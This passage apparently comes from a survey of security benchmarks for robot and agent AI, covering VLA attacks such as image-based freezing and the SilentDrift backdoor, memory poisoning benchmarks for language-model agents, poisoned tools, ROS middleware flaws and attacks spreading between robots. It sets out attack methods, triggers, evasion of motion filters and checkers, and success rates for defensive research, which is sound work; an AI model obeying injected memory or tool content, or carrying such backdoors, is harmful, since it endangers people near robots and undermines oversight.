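Task success fell the most, to 43.1%, in a model that outputs no predicted future when it runs, so it cannot be tested for a mismatch between predicted future and action. The evidence for such a mismatch comes from two other models, one that generates the future and the actions jointly and one that first predicts the future and then works out the actions. The table shows their success on LIBERO.

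| Condition | Joint model | Future-first model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Random noise | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Attack on actions only | 61.5% | 66.1% |
| Attack that also preserves the prediction | 63.0% | 67.0% |

Random noise of the same maximum strength causes most of the damage, and the attacks add only 8 to 10 points. Trying to preserve the prediction barely weakened the second attack, but it reduced the average change in the predicted future by only about 7%, from 14.01 to 13.04 on the paper's scale. The reduction was consistent, appearing on 39 of LIBERO's 40 tasks, but it is so small that a monitor that could detect the first attack might well detect the second.

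The results also vary between simulators. In RoboTwin, the prediction-preserving attack cut the joint model's success only from 93.3% to 87.0%. The prototype took several seconds to compute each change, which is too slow for most moving robots. Much of this time was spent collecting statistics, according to the paper. There were no tests on physical robots.

A useful defence test would compare the predicted future with what the robot's chosen actions do. An unsafe plan could pass a check of the prediction alone if the prediction shows a mug going into the cupboard while the arm carries it over the edge of the counter.

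### Actions that the checker wrongly approves

The missing measure for runtime safety checkers is the predicted-safe-but-unsafe rate. Liu and colleagues propose it as the main measure of whether an attacker has subverted a checker, along with the checker's confidence and the share of dangerous actions it stops. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe:

| | Checker approves | Checker blocks | Total |
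|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Unsafe actions | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Of the 910 actions the checker approved, 30 (3.3%) are unsafe. This means it missed 30% of the 100 unsafe actions. The first rate measures how far the robot's owner can trust an approval, and the second measures how well the checker catches unsafe actions. A developer who published only the first could make a weak checker look reliable.

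The share of approved actions that are unsafe also depends on how often the robot proposes something dangerous. If only 10 of the 1,000 actions were unsafe and the checker made errors at the same rates, it would approve 3 unsafe actions and 968 safe ones. That share would fall to 0.3%, although the checker had not improved. An attacker who sends the robot many dangerous requests would raise it again.

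Neither figure measures how many safe actions the checker blocks. Here it blocks 20 of 900, or 2.2%. A checker that blocked every action would never approve an unsafe one, and RoboSafe came close to blocking every action in the guardrail benchmark.

In a simulator, a tester can save the state, run each blocked action in a copy and record what happens. On a real robot, the tester can't observe what a blocked action would have done. Suppose a checker approves 910 actions, 30 of which cause harm, and blocks 90. The share of unsafe actions it missed could be anywhere from 25% (30 of 120, if all the blocked actions were dangerous) to 100% (30 of 30, if none were). Human reviewers or a simulated replay could narrow this range, but both can be wrong about an action that never took place.

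## Execution, feedback and recovery

A plan can pass every check and still go wrong while the robot carries it out. The arm may freeze halfway, or drift off course before the robot gets a new camera image it can use to correct the movement. If the robot later learns from a false record of what happened, its performance on other tasks can suffer too.

### From actions to motion

A typical VLA commands small changes in the gripper's position, which add up:

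xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ

Here x is the position and u the commanded change. Running a large model before every small movement would be too slow, so many models output K actions at once, called an action chunk. Chunks also make the movement smoother. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes of 10 to 100 actions. If a robot carries out 10 actions per second, a chunk of 50 lasts five seconds, and the model uses no new camera image during that time. The motor controllers still check that the joints reach their commanded positions, but not that those positions are right for the task.

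The robot's logs record the images, the actions and the result. Developers can add these logs to the next round of training, often with corrections from a person who took over when the robot made a mistake.

### Reward and safety cost

The coverage table by Liu and colleagues lists three simulators for this stage: Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym. All three measure safety separately from task success.

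The oldest is OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), in which a simulated robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against simply subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. A small penalty leaves the robot unsafe, and a large one can stop it from learning the task. Their benchmark instead looks for the policy that maximises

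E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ is the reward at step t and d is a limit on the total cost. The cost cₜ is 1 whenever the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a fragile vase or a moving obstacle, and 0 otherwise.

Ray and colleagues report the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost per step throughout training. The average matters for robots that learn in the real world, where accidents during training do damage. Across 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts its penalty as it learns, cut the cost above the limit by 97% compared with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. But it earned only 24% as much reward.

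*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) extends this design with more robots, camera-only tasks and tasks for several robots. It also adds new kinds of cost. In one task, a robot hand incurs a cost whenever a finger joint bends more than 10° either way, although the joint can reach 20°.

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) simulates simpler machines, a cart that balances a pole and a drone that moves in one or two dimensions. It can measure how far a machine strays from its intended path and how much of the time it breaks a constraint. Testers can add noise or sudden jolts to the machine's commands and sensor readings, change its mass or dimensions, and push it with outside forces. A second program can choose those forces to make the controller fail, which makes this simulator the closest of the three to a security test.

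Safety cost alone is indirect evidence of security. Suppose a robot breaks a vase in one of every 1,000 random room layouts. Its average cost is tiny, but an attacker who can recreate that layout can make it break a vase every time. A backdoored robot may also have the same cost as a clean one if the trigger never appears in the test. To measure security, a tester has to run the same tasks with and without a specified attacker and report the increase in cost.

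### Collision tests for VLAs

Several recent suites apply safety cost to VLAs. In the original LIBERO tasks, the arm rarely collides with objects, so *VLSA* (2025) introduced SafeLIBERO, a version built around collision hazards. A run continues after a collision, so the arm can hit something and still complete its task.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks simulated runs for excessive force, disturbed objects, unstable grasps and contact between the robot's own parts. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks on average, yet 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. An attack test would need to use these rates as its baseline.

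*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) measures collisions by robots that follow written directions, and *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tests whether VLMs recognise contact or imminent contact when robots work near people. Developers can also use safety costs to improve a model, and *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that its training method reduced cumulative cost by an average of 57% across five benchmarks.

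These suites measure accidents in ordinary operation. VLA-Risk tests attacks in 3,784 trials that alter images or instructions, but Li and colleagues list its measures as task success and attack success, not contact. ANNIE, an attack suite from 2025, may come closest to combining attacks with safety scores, since Liu and colleagues list it among attacks that make robots break safety constraints. SafeVLA-Bench scores runs after they finish, so a tester could also apply it to runs recorded under attack.

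### Freezing the robot

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a faint change to the camera image can make a VLA stop moving, whatever its instruction. SpatialVLA and π0 mark the end of each action block with a special symbol, and they stop acting if they output it too early. For OpenVLA, the attack tries to make the model output an action that means "do nothing".

The attacker knows the model's weights but not the user's instruction, so the image must work with many instructions. The table shows how often the altered images froze each model, averaged over four LIBERO sets.

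| How the image was prepared | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Against one instruction | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| Against 20 randomly chosen instructions | 49% | 92% | 25% |
| Against 20 instructions from a language model | 70% | 93% | 49% |
| FreezeVLA, which also rewords those 20 to resist freezing | 73% | 95% | 60% |

Most of the improvement came from using many instructions, and the rewording added only 2 to 11 percentage points. AttackVLA reports the same averages for FreezeVLA to the nearest percentage point, so its figures may not be an independent replication.

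Wang and colleagues argue that freezing is unusually persistent because a motionless arm keeps receiving the same view, whereas a wrong movement changes the camera's view and can weaken the attack. This is plausible, but their main tests score individual images, so they do not show how long a working robot would stay frozen or whether it would resume its task once the image returned to normal. The team did not test physical robots.

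A frozen robot arm can look as if it has finished or is waiting for an instruction. A benchmark that penalizes only forbidden contact may also give it a perfect score, even if it stopped while holding a pan over a lit burner. Penalizing missed deadlines or unattended hazards would detect this failure.

### Drift within a block of actions

In SilentDrift, the arm keeps moving but misses its target. Xu and colleagues plant a backdoor by altering about 2% of the training demonstrations, or one per task. When a small coloured dot appears in the camera image as the gripper nears an object, the model adds a slight error δ to each action. Within a block, these errors add up:

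drift = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

An error of 1 mm per action adds up to 5 cm over a block of 50 actions, which is enough to miss a mug. By the time the model receives a new image, it may be too late to recover.

Xu and colleagues tested two models on the four LIBERO sets. They define attack success rate (ASR) as the relative drop in the backdoored model's success rate when the trigger is present.

| Model | Clean model's task success | Backdoored model's task success, no trigger | ASR |
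|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

With the trigger present, the robots still completed 6–7% of their tasks. As with other scores based on failed tasks, a gripper that misses its object counts the same as one that hits someone's hand. The attack may not work on every model, since it scored 0% in Syeda and Elmahallawy's test on SmolVLA.

Increasing the block's length from one action to four made the attack much more successful, and further increases made less difference. Shortening a block from 50 actions to 10 might therefore provide little protection, and the model would have to run five times as often. Some robots average overlapping blocks to smooth out random errors, but Xu and colleagues show mathematically that a slow drift in one direction can survive this averaging.

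They also argue that the drift is too smooth for a motion filter to detect, but they do not run such a filter in their main experiments. By their formula, the added movement per step is largest at the end of the attack window, so a filter might detect the sudden change when it disappears, unless the arm stops moving at the same moment. An abrupt version caused about as many failures as the smooth one, so the smoothness helps only to hide the attack.

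### Differences between simulation and reality

Developers often prepare robots for real conditions by training them in simulators with varied friction, lighting and object weights. This helps only if the real conditions fall within the range covered. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose conditions outside that range without touching the robot's software. For instance, if a simulator covered only dry floors, someone could pour oil where a delivery robot has to turn.

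A world model trained in the same simulator might wrongly predict that the robot will grip the floor, and a safety checker relying on this prediction would approve the turn. Liu and colleagues infer this threat from research on making robots work outside simulation, and cite no experiment in which an attacker searched for conditions that cause this failure.

Yuan and colleagues found that training a controller against one kind of disturbance did not protect it against another. They trained it to balance a pole while an adversary disturbed its commands. The controller coped well with noise in those commands but was less robust when the length of the pole changed.

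A benchmark could turn this into a security test by letting an attacker make limited physical changes, such as a wet patch of a certain size or an extra 200 grams in a box. The attacker would look for changes that are harmless in the training simulator but cause accidents in a more accurate one. Testers would then repeat the worst cases on a real robot.

### Learning from false experience

Feedback poisoning occurs when a robot stores a corrupted outcome as ordinary experience and uses it in a later update. An attacker might falsify the record of a dropped mug, or take over the controls and steer the robot across a forbidden area so that it learns that crossing is safe. The first accident may be minor, but the learned behavior can persist after the attack ends.

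Suppose a robot has tried a certain grasp 100 times and held the mug 40 times. The robot only uses grasps with a recorded success rate of at least 60%, so it avoids this one. An attacker changes 30 of the recorded drops to successes, which raises the recorded rate to 70%, and the robot starts using the grasp. If the new records are accurate and the true rate is still 40%, the recorded rate falls back to 60% after 50 more attempts, in which the robot drops the mug 30 times.

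False failures can last even longer. If the attacker makes a good grasp look like a failure, the robot stops using it and collects no evidence that would correct the mistake.

The evidence for feedback poisoning is less direct than the evidence for freezing and drift. Liu and colleagues say that isolated papers have demonstrated it, but they draw mainly on related work, including methods that teach robots through human corrections and attacks on ordinary training data. That work makes the threat credible, because a robot that trains on its own logs is open to the same kind of manipulation as one that trains on a shared dataset. It does not show how many false records an attacker would need or how long the effect would last in a working robot.

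Freezing and drift could also lead to feedback poisoning. If a monitor misclassified a frozen arm as having finished its task, the log would record a success. Neither FreezeVLA nor SilentDrift retrains a model on the logs of attacked runs to test this.

### Measuring recovery

Most attack tests end when the robot completes or fails its task, so they cannot detect lasting damage. Liu and colleagues recommend that testers keep going after the attack stops. A test of this kind needs a fixed attack window, with a known start and end, and at least three measurements:

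- time to detection, from the start of the attack to the first correct alarm;
- time to recovery, from the end of the attack until performance returns to normal and stays there;
- performance after retraining, once the robot has learned from logs that include the attack.

Suppose a robot normally shelves 95% of its mugs, and the testers count anything above 90% as recovered. An attack runs from minute 10 to minute 15. The robot raises an alarm at minute 12, and its success rate rises above 90% at minute 40 and stays there. Detection took 2 minutes from the start of the attack, and recovery took 25 minutes from its end. If the robot never recovers in some trials, the testers should report how many, because an average over only the other trials would make recovery look faster than it was. ARB4WM's half-trial attacks have a fixed window, but the benchmark's main score averages the whole trial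 and doesn't measure recovery time.

Testers should also record what made recovery possible. A robot that resumes work after a person picks up a fallen mug has not shown that it can recover by itself. Some recovery methods use a learned model to fill in for corrupted sensor readings. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such a method if it relies on poisoned observations.

To measure the effect of retraining, testers could train two copies of the same model, one on logs that include the attacked period and the other on an equal number of logs from normal operation, then compare them with no attack under way. Testing a third copy, trained on the first copy's logs with suspicious records removed, would show whether the clean-up works. Slower detection also leaves the developer with more records to check. If a robot logs 20 tasks an hour and the alarm comes after three hours,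 there are 60 suspect records. Liu and colleagues recommend storing robot logs, human corrections, simulated rollouts and trusted test records separately, which would make the suspect records easier to find.

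## Poisoned memory, tools and updates

Retraining on false logs changes a robot's model, but poisoned memory can change its behaviour without retraining, because the robot consults its stored records whenever it plans. Three benchmarks published between June and November 2026 measure memory poisoning in language-model agents that do office work such as handling email and files. No equivalent benchmark appears to follow a robot through many tasks.

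### What a robot keeps and calls on

A household robot has to remember where things are after they leave its camera's view. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two common forms of this spatial memory: maps that attach labels to positions, and scene graphs, which record objects and the relations between them, such as a mug inside a cupboard. *MessyMem* (2026) gives each object in its scene graph an identifier, a 3D position and a list of properties, and links these to selected camera images. After the arm handles something, a vision-language model adds what the robot learned, such as what a drawer contains or whether an action worked.

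A robot may also store its owner's preferences, records of past tasks, manuals, and skills, which are reusable procedures for jobs such as loading a dishwasher. It may call online tools and cloud models, install software updates, and exchange messages with other robots.

Spatial records also become inaccurate without an attacker, because people move things. DynaMem stores timestamps, source images and observation counts in its map so that it can update old entries. According to *Physical AI*, DynaMem succeeded in 70% of pick-and-drop tasks in changing surroundings, compared with 30% for OK-Robot, which uses a fixed map. A security test therefore has to distinguish planted errors from outdated records.

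### How a false entry spreads

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe an agent's memory with two operations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = ρ(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁)

At the end of session t, the update U adds the session's record τ to the memory M. At the start of the next session, the retrieval step ρ uses the new request x to select the entries c that the agent will read. The update may copy the record word for word, summarise it or merge it with older entries, so a false instruction can remain in memory in different words.

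Suppose a visitor leaves a note in the kitchen saying that the household keeps its bleach beside the drinking glasses. The robot reads the note while tidying, and its memory system saves the claim as a user preference. A week later, after the note is gone, the owner asks the robot to put away the shopping. The robot retrieves the preference and puts the bleach beside the glasses. It then saves its record of the task as a successful example. Deleting the false preference would still leave this second entry supporting the same mistake.

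Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways for such content to enter an agent's memory:

- the agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something;
- it follows a standing policy to save anything that seems useful;
- it summarises a long session when it runs out of space;
- it turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

A poisoned skill is especially risky because it directly controls what the agent does. Some agents also refine their skills with use and treat every step that ran without an error as correct, so a malicious step can become harder to remove over time.

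Robots can store false entries in their maps too. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests how stickers with misleading words affect a simulated household robot that labels each small block of space in its map. In several trials, the robot read a sticker, stored the false label and explored for several more seconds. It then came back to pick up the sticker, relying on the map rather than a new look at the scene. The false entry outlasted the observation that caused it, but the trials show this only within one task.

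### AgentPoison

AgentPoison (2024), by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, is an early attack on agents' memory. The attacker places malicious records in an agent's memory or knowledge base and uses a trigger to make the agent retrieve them. Li and colleagues note in *Safety in Embodied AI* that its targets include a driving agent and a healthcare agent. The attack is relevant to embodied AI because a car that plans using stored experience could repeat a dangerous example.

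Dash and colleagues point out that AgentPoison needs direct access to the memory, which an outsider often lacks. AgentPoison therefore shows what malicious records can do once they are in the memory, but not how easily someone could put them there.

In their July 2026 coverage table, Liu and colleagues pair AgentPoison with AGENTSAFE, whose hazardous instructions do not test persistence.

### MPBench

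MPBench (Dash et al., June 2026) covers an earlier step of the attack than AgentPoison. The attacker can only place content in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and has no direct access to the agent's memory. The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases in six classes. In each case, the agent first does a task that exposes it to the malicious content, then receives a related request in a new session.

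Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows how often each agent stored the malicious instruction and how often a stored instruction affected the second session.

| Attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, acted on if stored | Hermes, stored | Hermes, acted on if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
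| Request that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Malicious step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

The paper's headline attack success rate of about 50% is the average of 34% and 67%, so it counts every instruction that reached memory, even if the agent never acted on it. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives the share of attacks that changed later behaviour, which is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

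Much of this difference comes from memory design, since both agents used the same model. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its stored memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. A robot that has to recall a user's allergies without being asked would probably work more like Hermes.

PromptArmor, the best of four filters designed to detect prompt injection, detected 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable warning signs, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experience. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory poisoning helped little. Dash and colleagues recommend checking what an agent writes to memory and recording where each entry came from, so that the agent could give a stranger's note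 less weight than its owner's words.

### MemForm

An attacker may not need to invent anything. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested whether genuine records can mislead an agent if someone influences which ones it keeps or the order in which it processes them. Their October 2026 benchmark contains 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version, and covers five kinds of manipulation:

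- content: the attacker writes a false entry directly;
- evidence: false records replace some of the genuine ones;
- scope: the agent applies a lesson outside the situation that supports it;
- selection: the agent keeps a misleading subset of genuine records;
- path: the agent processes the same genuine records in a misleading order.

For example, a kitchen robot might learn from several successful meals that metal trays are safe to heat. If it cooked all those meals in an oven, every record is true, but applying the lesson to a microwave would be dangerous.

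The attacks worked on all six models tested. In multiple-choice tests, their average success rate ranged from 35% against Claude Sonnet 5 to 84% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models answered in their own words, it ranged from 49% to 87%.

In follow-up tests, the selection and order of records misled DeepSeek-V4-Flash in ways that checking each record for lies would not have prevented. The model kept to the correct behaviour on 29% of the questions when given a misleading subset of the records, compared with 96% when given the full set. When only the order changed, it did so on 42% with the attacker's order and 78% with a random order.

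Pan and colleagues also tested five defences on this model. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time on average. A keyword filter changed nothing, and the best defence, A-MemGuard, lowered the average to 50.6%. Nearly all of that improvement was against attacks on the order of records, whose success rate fell from 57% to 21%.

The scoring rule limits what these results can show about robots. An attack counts only on questions that the model answers correctly both with clean memory and with no memory. This would normally exclude a question such as "where did you last see the medicine?", which a robot cannot answer without memory, even though such questions are a main reason for giving a robot memory.

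### MemoryDojo

MPBench checks only one later session, while MemoryDojo (November 2026) follows agents for up to 60 and measures how often a single poisoned observation affects later tasks. Its 155 task sequences involve office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker's only action in each run is to add text to one tool result.

Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems. A run counts as affected if the agent does what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. A second measure is the share of all later tasks in which this happens:

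task reach = affected later tasks / all later tasks

Task reach is the share of tasks after an attack that go wrong in the way the attacker intended. If an agent does 20 tasks and 5 of them go wrong in this way, task reach is 25%. In the published results, task reach equals the share of later tasks in which the agent retrieves the poisoned content, multiplied by the share of those tasks in which it then acts on that content. A defence can therefore reduce task reach by preventing either the retrieval or the action.

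For each memory system, they tested a basic version of the malicious text and one that another language model had improved. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that stay within one type of work.

| Memory system | Runs affected, basic | Runs affected, improved | Later tasks affected, improved | Poisoned retrievals with a rewritten copy, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 44% | 63% |
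| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 9% | 37% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 46% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 30% | 52% |

The last column covers all cases in which the agent retrieved a later copy of the poison, with or without the original. The agent creates these copies when it writes the poison into memory again during later tasks. With A-MEM, deleting only the original entry would have left a copy in 63% of the poisoned retrievals, if the copies already existed by then.

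Storing the poison does not guarantee that the agent will see it again. Graphiti stored it in every run with the improved text but retrieved it in only 31% of later tasks. One reason is that Graphiti returns short facts about relationships instead of the full stored text, and these facts may omit the malicious part.

The attack was weaker when the agent already had a history of ordinary use. When Yang and colleagues first added about 50 ordinary conversations to each memory, the attack affected no later tasks with Letta. With Memora, it affected 45% of runs but only 5% of later tasks. A test that starts with an empty memory may therefore exaggerate the danger to a robot that has worked in the same home for months. The main experiments do not test any defences.

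### What carries over to robots

Many robots use language models as planners, so a false preference or skill could affect them much as it affects an office agent. The percentages may differ for robots, however, because a robot also has to retrieve the entry at the right moment and be physically able to perform the action.

Robots have one advantage in that they can check some memories against the world. If a robot's map places the mug in the cupboard but its camera shows an empty shelf, the robot can correct the map. This works only if the robot looks again before acting, which the one in *Not What You Asked For* did not always do. A camera also cannot confirm many preferences and rules, such as whether the owner wants the back door left unlocked at night.

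Spatial memory needs different tests from text memory. MPBench and MemoryDojo use a language model to judge whether an entry still carries the attacker's meaning. In a simulated home, a tester could instead compare each object's stored position with its true position, which would take less compute and be more reliable. Restoring a map from old images may fail, though, because the image that caused the error may still show the misleading sticker.

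The closest embodied benchmark is the Multi-Stage Risk Benchmark (MSRB) in *S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026). It gives a language-model agent 15 household actions, such as putting down an object, pouring and turning on an appliance. One of its six types of risk is a malicious memory that contains a hazardous request and a plan for carrying it out. Without a defence, the agent carried out the hazardous behaviour in every memory test.

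A-MemGuard prevented all of these failures and let the agent finish all its harmless tasks, although the same defence achieved little in MemForm. A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that several retrieved memories lead to and discards any memory whose reasoning disagrees with the rest. This probably works well against a single obviously dangerous record but badly against many genuine records that lead to the same conclusion.

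MSRB places the malicious record directly in memory and tests its immediate effect. It does not measure whether a robot would itself store the record, retrieve it weeks later or write it into new entries.

### What a robot memory benchmark would need

A useful benchmark could follow a robot through 30 sessions in a simulated home over several simulated weeks. The robot would keep a map, an object list, user preferences and records of past episodes. People would move objects between sessions, so some entries would become outdated without any attack. The attacker would have one chance to mislead the robot, for example with a label, a spoken remark or a document, and would then leave.

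Each sequence would need four versions:

- one with no attack;
- one with an innocent mistake, such as a mislabelled jar;
- one with the attack;
- one in which someone discovers the attack halfway through and tries to repair the memory.

The innocent mistake shows how much of the damage comes from the robot's general sensitivity to errors. The tester should also vary the delay between the attack and the first task that could use the false entry, because a robot that resists an attack after one day may not resist it after a month.

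In each session, the tester would record whether the false entry was still in memory, whether the robot retrieved it, whether it affected the plan, and what happened physically. If the robot planned to put bleach beside the glasses but dropped the bottle in the hallway, the plan would cause no harm, but the spill could.

If H is the share of tasks that end in harm, ARB4WM's recovery formula can also score a repair:

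repair = (H_attacked − H_repaired) / (H_attacked − H_clean)

Suppose a robot causes harm in 2% of tasks with no attack, 14% after an attack and 8% after its owner deletes the original false entry. Repair is (14 − 8) / (14 − 2) = 0.5, so half the added harm remains. The tester would then search for copies in summaries, skills and maps, delete those too, and run the same tasks again.

Erasing the robot's whole memory would remove every false entry, but it would also remove correct ones, such as where the medicine belongs and which foods its owner cannot eat. The benchmark should therefore report how many correct entries survive the repair. MemSecBench (Pan and colleagues), a benchmark for language-model agents, already covers recovery from memory poisoning, and its approach could be a starting point for a robot version.

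### Poisoned tools and skills

A tool can mislead a robot through its output, as when a recipe service might return cooking instructions with an unrelated command added at the end. MSRB includes this attack and can be reused because its agent calls household actions and its tasks have harmless counterparts. With no defence, the agent carried out the hazardous behaviour in 55% of these tests. A defence called ParseData, which extracts only the information the agent expected, reduced this to zero. A rule-based defence, AgentSpec, reduced it to 1.5%, but Xiao and colleagues caution that its rules closely match the dangers in the benchmark.

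MPBench is the only reusable test for stored skills, and it covers only software agents. A robot version would need to run each skill in new settings. A grasping routine that is safe with a plastic cup may break a glass, and people may not notice the problem until the robot first picks up a glass.

### Middleware and cloud links

An attacker who can forge the messages between a robot's cameras, planner and motors may not need to mislead the model. Gong and colleagues describe a study that found internet-connected robots running the original ROS without authentication, so a stranger could list their sensors and motors and send them commands. ROS 2 has security extensions called SROS2, but another study found flaws in them that could let attackers read confidential messages or send messages to restricted parts of a robot.

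Attackers can also target the link between a robot and a language model in the cloud. In an experiment with a robot vacuum cleaner, an attacker on this link could remove reports of obstacles or replace a safe reply with an unsafe motor command. Filtering the user's request would not help, because the attacker changes the messages after the user has spoken.

A reusable tool addresses part of this problem by modeling how the components of a ROS 2 system communicate and checking the model for unsafe patterns. It looks for design weaknesses but does not measure how a robot behaves during an attack. None of the surveys describes a shared benchmark that forges, delays or drops middleware messages and scores the physical result. Like the multi-sensor suite, such a benchmark would also need control trials with ordinary faults, in this case late or missing messages.

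### Software updates

Gong and colleagues describe a tampered SROS2 software package that steals a robot's security credentials. The attacker can then send false commands or sensor readings that pass the robot's identity checks. They also list over-the-air update services among the possible entry points in commercial robots.

A third study put backdoors in adapters for language models that control ROS 2 robots. The backdoors worked more reliably when they changed the structured commands sent to the robot than when they changed the model's written reasoning. A second language model could catch commands that didn't match the user's request, but added a substantial delay.

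There appears to be no reusable benchmark for robot updates. Such a benchmark could give a robot a mix of genuine updates, tampered updates and old versions with known flaws, then count how many bad updates the robot installs and how many good ones it rejects. Some tampered updates should carry a valid signature, because an attacker who compromises the developer's systems could produce one. The benchmark should also check whether the robot can return to a safe version and whether stolen credentials still work afterwards.

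### Attacks that spread between robots

Robots that work together may share a map, a task list or a memory, so one false claim can reach the whole team. In one run described in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), two robots called Alice and Bob shared a memory. Malicious content from Alice's entries appeared in Bob's reasoning at step 6 and in Bob's own part of the memory at step 17. Bob carried out the attacker's action at step 26, so a test that stopped when the team finished its assigned work at step 13 would have recorded no harm.

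In other tests in the same paper, the robots were supposed to put away a mug but broke it in 19 of 20 runs. They also broke an egg they were supposed to slice in 19 of 20 runs, but found a way to finish the task in five of those 19.

Liu and colleagues in Wuhan list several other attacks on teams of robots, including InfectBot, in which one compromised robot spreads unsafe actions to others. They call benchmarks for infection radius and propagation depth a promising direction, which suggests that neither has a standard test. Infection radius could be the number of other robots affected, and propagation depth the number of steps in the longest chain of transmission. If a compromised delivery robot tells three others that a blocked corridor is clear, and one of them tells a fourth, the radius is four and the depth is two.

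A shared benchmark would also need to vary how the robots decide whom to trust. Some defences check who made a claim and look for independent evidence. Others limit how long a faulty robot can affect the team, or let robots build a blocklist from misbehaviour they observe. A compromised robot could falsely accuse others to get them blocklisted, so the benchmark should count how many honest robots the team excludes.

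## Measuring an attack across stages

A false memory, a misleading sign or a tampered model file causes physical harm only after its effects pass through several later stages. Most benchmarks test one stage, and adding up their scores does not give the total harm.

### Why stage scores do not add up

The tests use different robots, tasks, attackers and scores. EVA-VLA counts a simulated arm's failed tasks, RedPhys counts wrong answers about still images, and MPBench counts the false entries that software agents store. Two rules for scoring backdoors gave the same models scores of 100% and 0%.

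AI agents that work only with software have the same problem. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba et al., 2026) examined 11 benchmarks and found that "attack success" could mean producing a forbidden sentence, choosing a malicious tool, leaking information or changing an outside system. It recommends separating three outcomes: a change in the model's response, a change in the agent's goal or chosen action, and a verifiable harmful change in the world.

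A successful attack at one stage also changes the conditions at the next. Suppose a printed pattern gives a robot a false view of the scene in 50 of 100 trials, and the robot then always proposes a dangerous action. In a separate test, its safety checker missed 10% of dangerous actions. Multiplying the rates gives an estimate of 5 harmful trials. But if the checker relies on the same false view, it might miss 80% of these actions, resulting in 40 harmful trials. One attack can also block another. For example, an attack that freezes the robot's arm prevents it from carrying out a plan that another attack has poisoned.

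### Planning-level and execution-level success

Liu and colleagues in Wuhan recommend measuring an attack both in the robot's plan and in the final state of the world:

planning-level success = plans that adopt the attacker's goal / all tasks

execution-level success = final states that meet the attacker's goal / all tasks

transfer ratio = execution-level success / planning-level success

Suppose an attacker wants a kitchen robot to break glasses. In 200 tasks, the attack corrupts 120 plans, and 45 tasks end with a broken glass. Planning-level success is 60% and execution-level success is 22.5%. The transfer ratio, which is execution-level success divided by planning-level success, is 0.375.

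This does not mean that 37.5% of the corrupted plans led to harm. A robot can also break a glass while following a sound plan, for instance if a backdoor makes its gripper drift. The full counts might be:

| | Glass broken | Glass intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted plan | 35 | 85 | 120 |
| Sound plan | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 45 | 155 | 200 |

Only 35 of the 120 corrupted plans (29%) led to a broken glass, as did 10 of the 80 sound plans. If the attack had corrupted only 5 plans but 45 glasses had still broken, the ratio of broken glasses to corrupted plans would be 9. Testers should therefore publish all four counts, along with the number of glasses the robot breaks without an attack.

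*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates with a benchmark called ESTI-Bench. The attacker leaves the user's instruction alone but falsifies part of the text that describes the scene to a language-model planner. In one example, a robot told to pick up bread picks up a tomato. Each task is also run without an attack, and with harmless extra text of similar length and style. The table shows some of the results in the household simulator AI2-THOR.

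| Attack | Planner | Planning-level success | Execution-level success | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False scene description | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 48.1% | 0.48 |
| False scene description | GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.6% | 34.3% | 0.72 |
| Command added to the scene description | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.5% | 37.5% | 0.42 |
| Contextual jailbreak from BadRobot | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.7% | 6.7% | 0.78 |

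The weakest attack has the highest ratio. GPT-5.6 Luna also has a higher ratio than DeepSeek under the same attack, although the attacker reached the goal less often against it. Ranking attacks or planners by this ratio alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

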